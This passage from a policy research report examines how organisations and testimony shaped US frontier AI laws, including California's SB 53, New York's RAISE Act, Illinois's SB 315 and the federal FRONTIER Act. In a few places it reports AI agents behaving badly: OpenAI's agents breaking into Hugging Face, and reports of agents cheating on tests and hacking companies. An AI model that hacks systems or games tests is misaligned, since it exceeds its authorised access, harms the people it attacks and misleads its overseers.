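Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that freezing rules "won't work" because AI changes too fast. ARI answers that Congress would set only the list of risks and the regulator's powers, while officials updated the standards. But a federal agency must normally take public comments before it changes a binding rule. Khan defends this process because it makes rules predictable and limits companies' private influence over them. A regulator therefore cannot be both very fast and fully open, and ARI's emergency order covers only the most urgent cases.

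Slow rulemaking is most dangerous if Congress cancels state laws first. Khan warns that OpenAI's plan could leave a period in which state rules no longer apply and the federal tests do not yet exist. ARI's plan largely avoids this, because each state rule would stay in force until a federal rule that was at least as protective replaced it.

A shortage of expertise is harder to fix by careful drafting. According to Khan, a House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks computing power would not be the main constraint, because testing a model costs far less than training one. The difficulty is hiring specialists, because AI companies pay them much more. ARI proposes special pay and hiring powers like those of a national laboratory. Private verifiers could pay more than a government office, but at first they would compete for the same few specialists.

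The law also has to specify what happens when the examiners are late. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the safeguard would weaken when officials were busy. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. ARI doesn't say whether a release has to wait for an examination, so Congress would have to decide.

### Capture and competition

Frequent updates would make a regulator more dependent on companies' advice and therefore easier for them to capture. Khan writes that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous". An agency could have full legal authority and still adopt a standard that the companies shaped. Hiring from the companies would bring in expertise but also increase their influence.

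She proposes letting companies contribute while a public body writes the final methods, publishes them and has outsiders check them. ARI would also limit moves between the regulator and the companies, and rotate examiners regularly. These measures would reduce the risk of capture but not remove it. Private verifiers would face the same risk from the companies that pay them, so it does not by itself favour either plan.

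ARI's nine-year limit forces Congress to review a regulator that has become too close to the industry. But companies opposed to a strict regulator would only have to stop Congress from renewing the law, which is usually easier than persuading it to repeal one.

Opponents of binding rules also fear that America will fall behind foreign competitors. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that Congress could add guardrails "without in any way harming" the country's lead in AI. He overstates the case, since an order to halt a model is meant to delay it. ARI argues more cautiously that its rules would apply only to a few wealthy developers and would replace unpredictable government interventions with clear procedures. If officials are already blocking models without explaining their criteria, a clear rule might delay companies less than the present system does. Neither ARI nor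 Thune estimates how long examinations would take.

Foreign models also limit what American rules can achieve. Khan points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer observe how people use the model. A criminal in the United States could download a foreign model that no American official had examined, whether or not American models were tested.

The competition argument is strongest against long delays, such as ARI's halt without a time limit, and weakest against inspections that run alongside a company's normal work. It hardly applies to security, because stealing a model is one of the quickest ways for a foreign competitor to catch up. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would check how well a developer protects its models from theft.

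## How can anyone tell whether testimony changed a bill?

An organisation that asked for a clause and later found it in the law has a reason to claim credit. To check the claim, we would need to know whether the law would have included the clause if the organisation had not asked for it, and nobody can observe that.

Testimony's effect is harder to detect because legislators mostly work with people who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) built a theory of lobbying on this fact in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. In their model, lobbying is "a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence, and legislative labor" to carefully chosen legislators, rather than mainly a way to buy votes or change legislators' minds. A senator who cares about AI safety but has few staff can do more about it if a friendly group drafts the text, finds witnesses and counts likely votes.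 California comes close to making this arrangement official by letting outside organisations sponsor bills. Serlin and You (2026), who study lobbying on trade, also think the vote-buying account fits poorly with much of the evidence on how lobbyists work.

If Hall and Deardorff are right, a group can change a law without changing anyone's opinion, by helping legislators who already agree with it to work on a bill when they would otherwise have spent their time on something else. Neither a legislator's agreement with a group nor the lack of any change in the legislator's views is then good evidence of whether the group had influence. The test is whether the bill would have got as far, or contained as much, without the group's help.

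Several groups also tend to ask for the same thing. Encode's letter on SB 53 had 34 signatories, and any of them could claim a share of the credit. The letter might have mattered even if removing any one signature would have made no difference.

Policy organisations also do much of their work in private. E.J. Fagan, who studies think tanks, says in the Niskanen Center's *How Think Tanks Drive Polarization and Policy* that most think tanks think they are most effective as "surrogate staff for policymakers". Some very important think tanks have YouTube videos with only about a thousand views. Anyone who reads only the public record may credit a witness with a change that someone else brought about in a private phone call.

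### Four tests

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. **Timing:** the organisation asked for the change before it appeared in the bill.
2. **Wording:** the new text matches what the organisation proposed, preferably in a phrase that few others used.
3. **Credit:** the legislator or committee names the organisation as the source.
4. **Rival explanations:** industry pressure, a governor's veto, an incident in the news and other possible causes explain the change less well.

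The tests work best on one change at a time, because a group may win a clause on whistleblowers and lose one on audits. Researchers who study agency rules face the same problem. A rule can contain hundreds of obligations, so the fact that an agency issued it reveals very little about which commenters got what they asked for. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) matches 786,197 public comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency with individual obligations in the agency's rules.

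The usual way to test timing is to compare a draft with the final version. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which includes a hand-coded sample of 182 rulemakings, looks for cases in which a draft ignored environmental justice, activists raised it and the final policy addressed it. The study treats this only as possible evidence that the activists mattered, since officials might have added the subject anyway. Timing is more informative when it rules out a cause. A letter that arrived after an amendment cannot have caused it, although an earlier private conversation could have.

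Matching wording and timing are not enough to show that testimony changed a bill. In an invented example, a state senator introduces a bill in January that gives AI developers 30 days to report a serious incident. In March a safety group asks the committee to change this to "within ten days of discovering the incident", and in May the committee adopts exactly those words.

But the governor had vetoed a similar bill the year before because its deadline was longer than the ten days in a neighbouring state's law. In February the senator had privately promised the governor's staff to use the deadline clause from that law, and the safety group had copied its wording from the same law. The amendment would have happened without the group's letter. The senator might still thank the group at the hearing, because the letter made the amendment easier to defend. The change would then pass three tests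 and fail the fourth.

A group can also deserve partial credit. If the senator had promised the governor only "a shorter deadline", and the group alone had proposed ten days, the group could fairly claim credit for the figure but not for the decision to shorten the deadline.

### Matching the words

Software can apply the wording test to thousands of speeches. Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, used plagiarism-detection software to compare speeches at congressional hearings with the text of four financial laws. The software looked for shared strings of at least five words, with some allowance for near matches. Lerner then removed false matches by hand. Most of these were names of agencies or older laws.

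| Law | Speeches at hearings | Speeches with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | 244 | 40 | 16.4% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | 838 | 70 | 8.4% |
| Troubled Asset Relief Program (2008) | 2,076 | 49 | 2.4% |
| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | 7,353 | 500 | 6.8% |

Lerner argues that Congress borrows language when a subject is complex and members need help with the details. The 2008 bank rescue, which mainly let the Treasury buy bad assets, was simpler than the other laws and had the lowest share of matches. Across the four laws, speeches about oversight and regulation were more likely to match. In a separate analysis of Dodd-Frank that controlled for topic, the odds of a match were about 1.7 times as high for academics as for other speakers. Campaign donors had no reliable advantage.

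This is useful evidence that language from hearings reaches bills, but weak evidence about policy organisations, because the speakers included members of Congress and government officials. In Lerner's breakdown of the Dodd-Frank speeches, members gave 38% and think tanks less than 4%.

In the dissertation's main example, a speaker named Bill Foster proposed a three-digit credit rating, with each digit showing the risk of default under a different level of economic stress, and a section of the bill describes nearly the same scheme. The match is too specific to be an accident. But the speaker is almost certainly the Bill Foster who was then a congressman from Illinois, and a congressman's idea can get into a bill without any outside influence.

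The program also doesn't identify who wrote the words first. If a witness read a clause of the draft aloud, it would count as a match unless the researcher checked the dates. Lerner counts 158,113 "reused ideas" in the 500 matching Dodd-Frank speeches, or more than 300 per speech, which is implausibly many separate ideas. Presumably the same phrases matched many sections of the bill's five versions.

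The wording test can also miss influence, because officials often accept a point and write it in their own words. *DOCKET* (2026) examined 1,000 cases in which a public comment concerned a provision of a federal rule, using a language model to compare the comment with the proposed and final text. In 13.8% of cases, the final rule contained specific phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8%, the agency addressed the concern in its own language. A search for copied words would have missed more than half of these apparent successes. In the remaining cases, the agency rejected the suggestion (35.4%) or the texts only shared a topic (35.0%).

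Copying was more common when the agency added a new provision (26.0%) than when it modified an existing one (10.8%), so a new clause is a better place to look for a group's wording than a revised one. These figures are for agencies, which often have to respond to comments, and legislatures may copy at a different rate.

An accepted edit may also be trivial. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important federal rules, finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was about substance. An organisation that counts its accepted edits could therefore seem much more influential than it is.

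### Being heard and being thanked

Organisations often list their appearances before committees as achievements. An appearance shows that an organisation has access to legislators, but research suggests that access is a poor measure of influence.

Lerner also studied 133 think tanks, estimating their politics from their board members' campaign donations. Members of Congress cited the more ideologically extreme ones more often in speeches but called them to testify less often. The testimony finding is shaky because it loses statistical significance in an alternative model that fits the data much better. Think tanks that employed more former federal staff were cited more and called to testify more. Lerner concedes that citations and invitations probably reflect original influence less than support for positions that members already hold.

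*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of witnesses, covering 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. About 8% of the witnesses came from think tanks and universities, and about 25% were government officials. House committees invited relatively more witnesses from think tanks and universities when a hearing was not about a specific bill. When there was a bill, they invited more from trade associations, unions and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it.

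The timing test is hard to apply to think tanks because they get more of the invitations when legislators are still deciding what to write, before there is a draft to compare with the final law. If a think tank's main contribution is to put a subject on the agenda, comparing drafts won't show it.

Ban and colleagues also measured what witnesses contribute, using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. They counted words associated with analysis, such as words people use when they seek information or reason about a problem. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious groups the lowest. Officials used about 32 more of them than citizens did in an average testimony of 1,923 words. The count measures vocabulary, so a witness could score well with a bad argument, and it does not show whether anyone used the information.

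Another of their findings fits the theory that lobbying is a way of helping allies. In 1995, House Republican leaders abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. In the committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses who came from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24%, possibly because those committees had lost the staff who knew whom to invite. Outside help seems to work best when legislators have enough staff to use it.

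A public acknowledgement from a legislator is better evidence than an invitation, but it can mislead too. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love explains that they were building a record that would stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

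Legislators rarely need a record of a group's influence on a bill, but they have other reasons to name the group, such as rewarding an ally or borrowing its reputation. Their account is still better evidence than the organisation's own. Snider argues in *Think Tanks' Dirty Little Secret* that think tanks are under great pressure to claim credit for ideas and relatively little pressure to give it. The most convincing acknowledgements are specific, such as a committee analysis that attributes a particular amendment to a particular letter, while general thanks for a group's "leadership" prove very little.

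### Ruling out other causes

A law may give a group everything it wanted even if the group had no influence on it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, explains in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) that generations of researchers have found correlations between what governments decide and what interest groups want, yet still struggle to demonstrate capture. A rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself prove that the industry captured the regulator. Likewise, a new law that a safety group likes does not by itself prove that the group influenced it.

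Success rates are also limited as evidence of influence. *Policy Influence*, for example, includes a hand-coded sample of agency rules that records whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. That is a sensible measure of success, but a coalition that asked only for what officials already planned would get a perfect score.

Researchers can test competing explanations for a change by looking for facts that the explanations predict differently. A change caused by companies should resemble what they asked for and probably make their duties lighter. A change caused by a veto should address the governor's stated objections, and one caused by an incident should come after the incident and deal with something like it. A safety group has a strong claim when it asked for the change before the incident, companies opposed the request, and the governor had not asked for the same thing.

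Often the causes work together. A serious incident may persuade legislators to act within weeks, and they may then use whatever text is ready, such as a policy organisation's draft. The draft would then have shaped what they passed, even though the incident was the reason they acted.

### Where the tests run out for AI bills

Research on AI policy has so far described what people tell officials better than it has measured the effect. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the citations they counted influenced anyone, because many of the government's requests for comment have not led to a regulation. Leach's study of the Senate's AI hearings did not trace anyone's words into bills, and for some of its examples of witnesses influencing senators, the timing does not support the claim of influence.

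Matching testimony to bill text would be difficult because frontier AI rules already resemble each other, which CSIS attributes largely to the same participants taking part each time. A program would find many shared phrases without showing who introduced them. There is also little explicit credit to testimony. SB 53 mentions legislative testimony but does not name it as the source of any duty it imposes.

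Outsiders may be unable to tell when a group first asked for something without the position letters that California does not post. A bill's outside sponsors can also make requests before it is introduced, so the first public version may already contain what they wanted.

There are also too few laws on frontier models for statistics like Lerner's to be much use, so each case depends on judgement. The tests are weakest when an organisation succeeded by stopping something. If a group persuades a committee not to add a clause, the final text contains nothing to match with the group's testimony, and the only evidence may be an abandoned draft or the memory of someone who was in the room.

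## How did organisations shape California's SB 53 and later state laws?

By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models. The three laws share most of their definitions, so a clause that an organisation won or lost in California could also appear in, or be missing from, the other two. California left the best record because committee staff reprinted letters from both sides and listed the amendments, so readers can test claims of influence on individual clauses.

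### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 53 followed the defeat of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The earlier bill had three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action. The last two also sponsored SB 53.

SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer would have needed a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down completely, and an outside auditor. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the law's scope and set auditing standards. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train such a model. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10%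 of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. One change stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties unless a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. Besides asking for better evidence, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to its "stringent standards" for even the basic functions of large systems. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked three experts to propose a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley.

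### The working group's report

The experts' working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report recommended disclosure by developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any bill. Rishi Bommasani had also led the 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy. Reviewers of the draft ranged from Yoshua Bengio to the more sceptical Arvind Narayanan.

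Three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a bill on frontier safety, as Encode AI (2025) reported in a press release. Until then, the bill had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate had voted 37 to 0 for this narrower version, so the vote is poor evidence of support for the safety duties added later.

The working group meets the tests for influence more clearly than any advocacy group does. Its report came out before the July bill, and the bill's opening findings repeated several of the report's sentences almost word for word, including "Greater transparency, given current information deficits, can advance accountability, competition, and public trust". The findings named the working group, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* described the bill as enacting the group's recommendations. Findings impose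 no duties, but some of the duties in the bill also match the report. The experts wanted developers to be required to report incidents and members of the public to be able to report them, and SB 53 provides for both.

The sponsors' influence is harder to isolate because they attributed their ideas to the working group. This was sensible advocacy, since Newsom would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice. The Secure AI Project traced one numbered clause to a sentence in the working group's report, in a letter that the committee's staff reprinted in the July analysis of SB 53. The clause, which required a developer to explain its decision to release a model, was no longer in the bill by September. The sponsors can still claim some indirect credit for the report, because Newsom commissioned it after vetoing a bill that two of them had backed.

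### What changed between July and September

At the July hearing, the committee made the bill stricter. Its staff noted that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both included audits, and that the working group favoured outside evaluation. Wiener agreed to annual audits starting in 2030, which would give the auditing industry time to grow. He also agreed to penalties of up to $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The staff took the threshold from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier, before it supported the bill.

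The September amendments reversed much of this. The table compares the bill after each round and gives the closest request in the letters. "The coalition" is the California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade associations.

| Provision | July | September | Request on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | The Business Software Alliance objected that auditors had no comprehensive standards |
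| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million | Over $500 million | None found; the coalition opposed judging developers by size |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, for the worst repeat violations | $1 million per violation | The coalition wanted penalties only for material failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | The coalition did not want contractors defined as employees |
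| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | The coalition opposed giving the attorney general "unfettered" authority |
| Report on each new model | Detailed results and the reasons for release | Summaries, which may form part of an existing model card | The coalition asked for summaries and the use of model cards |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state | The coalition asked for broader confidentiality |

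The staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This credits the opponents with the amendments as a whole but does not show which opponent obtained which change.

The coalition's strongest claim to have influenced the bill concerns the level of detail required. The July bill required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail", and the coalition objected that this would help attackers and tie companies to outdated methods. The September bill required developers to describe only how they "approach" each subject. The coalition then thanked Wiener for the change.

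The coalition probably also influenced three exemptions. In July it suggested excluding "publicly available data", "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (presumably a slip for federal operations). By September the bill exempted information already available elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity by the federal government. Such a specific combination is unlikely to be a coincidence. The coalition also wanted to exclude cyber threats and theft by deception, but the bill still covered both.

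The coalition said that calling contractors "employees" could cause legal confusion, and suggested a new category of "covered person" that would protect both employees and contractors. The September bill dropped contractors instead. As a result, SB 53 does not protect an outside tester who finds a dangerous fault, although testers are among the people most likely to find one.

The September bill lowered the maximum penalty but removed protections for developers that committed minor violations. Under the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly created a grave danger. An accidental late report could cost at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to correct it. The September bill replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million and dropped the time to correct violations, although the coalition had asked for more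 time.

The reason for the higher revenue threshold is unclear. The coalition did not want developers judged by size at all, and the working group had cautioned against such thresholds. The change also did not address Newsom's complaint about ignoring smaller developers, because it excluded more of them. Someone may have asked for the higher threshold privately.

Newsom's views are the main rival explanation for the rest. He had vetoed one bill and could veto another, and his office may have negotiated with Wiener in private. His objection to stringent standards helps explain why SB 53 relied on disclosure from the start. Industry's objection better explains why the audits were dropped, because Newsom's own experts had favoured outside evaluation.

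Some letters were less well informed than others. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the version of the bill before the committee in July.

### The cost of a narrower definition

The July bill would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused death, injury, or damage to property, including intangible property. By September, one of the less noticed amendments, which later mattered a great deal, had removed property damage from that definition.

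In 2026, California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the July wording, the state might have argued that the agents were out of control and had damaged intangible property, though copying data does not necessarily damage it. The amendment ruled out that argument. The coalition had called the definitions vague and asked for a narrower focus, but it had not specifically asked for this change.

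Anthropic and the California Federation of Labor Unions first appeared on the list of supporters in September, after Wiener narrowed the bill. That list also included the University of California, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The coalition still opposed it unless Wiener made further changes.

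The sponsors lost the audits and the attorney general's power to update the law's scope, which the Secure AI Project's letter had praised. They kept the published frameworks, incident reports and some whistleblower protection. Without the sponsors, there might have been no bill, but the letters cannot prove that.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. New York has no equivalent of California's outside sponsors, and public accounts contain little information about which organisations helped draft the bill.

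Fitzgerald, in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, reports that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's bill. Hochul instead replaced the bill's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

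Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a requirement for annual independent audits, and protections for employees and contractors who raised safety concerns. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

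California's committee added the audits in July partly because New York's bill had them. California dropped them in September, and New York then dropped its own to match California.

Hochul's first offer was weaker than the final law. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists among the legislators' gains a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a duty to report when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Developers must also explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than how they "approach" them, which restored the idea that California's trade associations had removed. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so organisations that lost a clause in the legislature can try again there.

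The legislators did not win back a test based on spending on computation, which would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue.

The copied text shows only that Hochul used California's law, although copying is usually strong evidence of influence. California's trade associations had helped to narrow that law, so they influenced New York's act even if they never contacted Hochul. California's safety groups also influenced the act, because without SB 53 she would have had no ready-made text to offer and might have vetoed New York's bill.

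Why she wanted California's version is less clear. When Gounardes and Bores announced the signing, they said that technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill, but they did not mention her rewrite (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). NetChoice had asked for a veto, but she signed the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the alignment with California, but it did so after the signing, which shows only that it liked the result. She might also have preferred a tested text for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

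### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois legislators began with several competing bills. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented one bill on frontier safety and another that combined frontier safety with child protection. Another senator presented a bill that OpenAI had initiated. It would have shielded developers that followed approved safety rules from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that regulation was essential, while a witness from TechNet, a trade association, warned that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier".

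Private negotiations followed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in Springfield. The talks produced SB 315, which Edly-Allen backed instead of her own child safety bill because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) does not report whose red lines they were. Anthropic supported a House bill that kept the child protection rules, so it is unlikely to have objected to them.

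SB 315 follows the laws of California and New York closely but adds a yearly independent audit. Industry groups objected most to the audit. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told a House committee that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models (Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026)). His other objection, that startups could not afford the audits, was weaker because the requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

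The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. A week later, the Senate amended the bill to specify who could conduct an audit and what an audit should cover. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the amendments drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. The article is unusually explicit in crediting these groups, but it credits them for the amendments as a whole. Curran has the best claim to the rules on auditors' qualifications because he was the first to raise the problem in public.

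The audit requirement in Illinois is hard to credit to any one organisation. The working group's report had noted in 2025 that Illinois was already considering a bill with annual audits. The final wording also resembles the clause that California dropped. Both provide for audits of whether a developer has "substantially complied" and require technical expertise in the safety of these models. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Wisor as one of the advocates who helped to shape the law. The Secure AI Project had also sponsored SB 53, so it may have brought the idea to Illinois, but lawmakers could have read California's bill themselves.

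Support from both OpenAI and Anthropic probably made SB 315 easier to pass. Five senators voted against it, and the House passed it unanimously. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 the year before, but its witness told senators that California, New York and Illinois could create a "de facto national direction" by passing similar laws. Companies that dislike differing state rules have a reason to support a third law that resembles the first two. SB 315 creates no new liability, but it presumably leaves existing grounds for a lawsuit in place, so OpenAI did not get its liability shield.

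Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table compares the three laws and includes New York's original act.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | None | Yearly | None | Yearly |
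| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

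Illinois's auditors will check compliance but not adequacy. Wisor wanted the next law to give outsiders a larger role in judging the risks and deciding when a model is ready for release.

### What the laws' authors asked for next

On 3 September 2026, the five lead legislators behind the three laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which called on the leading laboratories to agree on a pace for developing more capable systems. The legislators wanted the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to let third parties verify that everyone followed it. The other signatories were Wiener, Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House.

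They said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, although the laws they wrote require disclosure and never require a developer to slow down. They cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and said that progress was likely to move faster than government action.

The five did not propose new clauses for their laws, and they stressed that a pacing agreement would not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies. They also did not specify what pace would be too fast, or what should happen if one laboratory refused to join. Without a law to enforce it, the agreement would be another voluntary promise, although outside verification would make a breach harder to hide. Anthropic moved towards this kind of pacing in November, when it decided on its own to delay training its next model.

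## How did organisations shape the federal bills of 2025 and 2026?

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so no organisation had helped to create a federal duty. But organisations helped to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws, and they probably changed the wording of bills that may still pass.

### The moratorium

In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on writing new AI rules. Congress had similarly limited federal rules on passenger safety in commercial spaceflight in 2004, while the industry was young.

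In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced every state AI law that was not generally applicable with "essentially nothing". The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May, the day after Kak asked a subcommittee to reject the moratorium.

Thierer's claim to have influenced the clause is fairly consistent with the timing. He had proposed a pause the year before, and his article on the 1,000 state bills, a figure Obernolte later repeated, came out days before the committee voted. But he testified a week after the vote, so his testimony could only help defend a clause already in the bill. Large technology companies also wanted relief from state laws and could afford far more lobbyists, so the clause might well have existed without him.

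In the Senate, a budget bill that avoids a filibuster may contain only provisions about money. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. AI safety groups campaigned against the moratorium alongside child safety groups, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses, but dropped the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

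The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn's change of mind mattered more, and she was concerned about children and Tennessee's musicians rather than catastrophic risk. Child safety groups and state officials therefore deserve more credit for this result than AI safety groups, although a broad coalition probably made it easier for her to withdraw from the deal.

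Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December, but only Congress or a court can override those laws.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in early June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three sponsors from each party (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

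Comparing the draft with the bill introduced seven weeks later is a good test of influence, because both texts are public and Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, published detailed requests in between. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Lori Trahan's office and on the bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

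| Provision | June draft | July bill | What Bullock asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | Preemption limited to those three subjects |
| Developers that must publish a framework | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | No request |
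| Outside checks | A licensed IVO checks both compliance and adequacy | Any competent auditor checks compliance; a licensed IVO judges adequacy at the very largest developers | Clear consequences for a developer whose precautions are inadequate |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | No request |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reporting a breach of federal law | No provision | Protection for reporting serious dangers that break no law |
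| Emergency order to stop a model | No provision | Yes | "Somewhat stronger federal authorities" |

### Preemption

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace too many state laws. His concern was the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier federal statute had used to preempt state law. He expected courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. By the same reasoning, a state law requiring chatbot companies to protect children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

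He suggested instead that Congress replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks with strong federal ones. The July bill names exactly those three subjects. It would also let states protect minors from harm by AI, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases of it.

This passes the tests of timing and wording, but the sponsors' credit is more general. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, says that the sponsors reworked the draft over "seven weeks of stakeholder feedback" to narrow its preemption, but it does not say whose feedback produced which change. Bullock's own essay also suggests another explanation. Some commentators already read the draft as displacing only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so the sponsors may only have clarified what they had always meant. Child safety advocates also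 opposed the broad version. Outside pressure as a whole very probably narrowed the clause, and the Institute for Law and AI probably helped define the narrower version.

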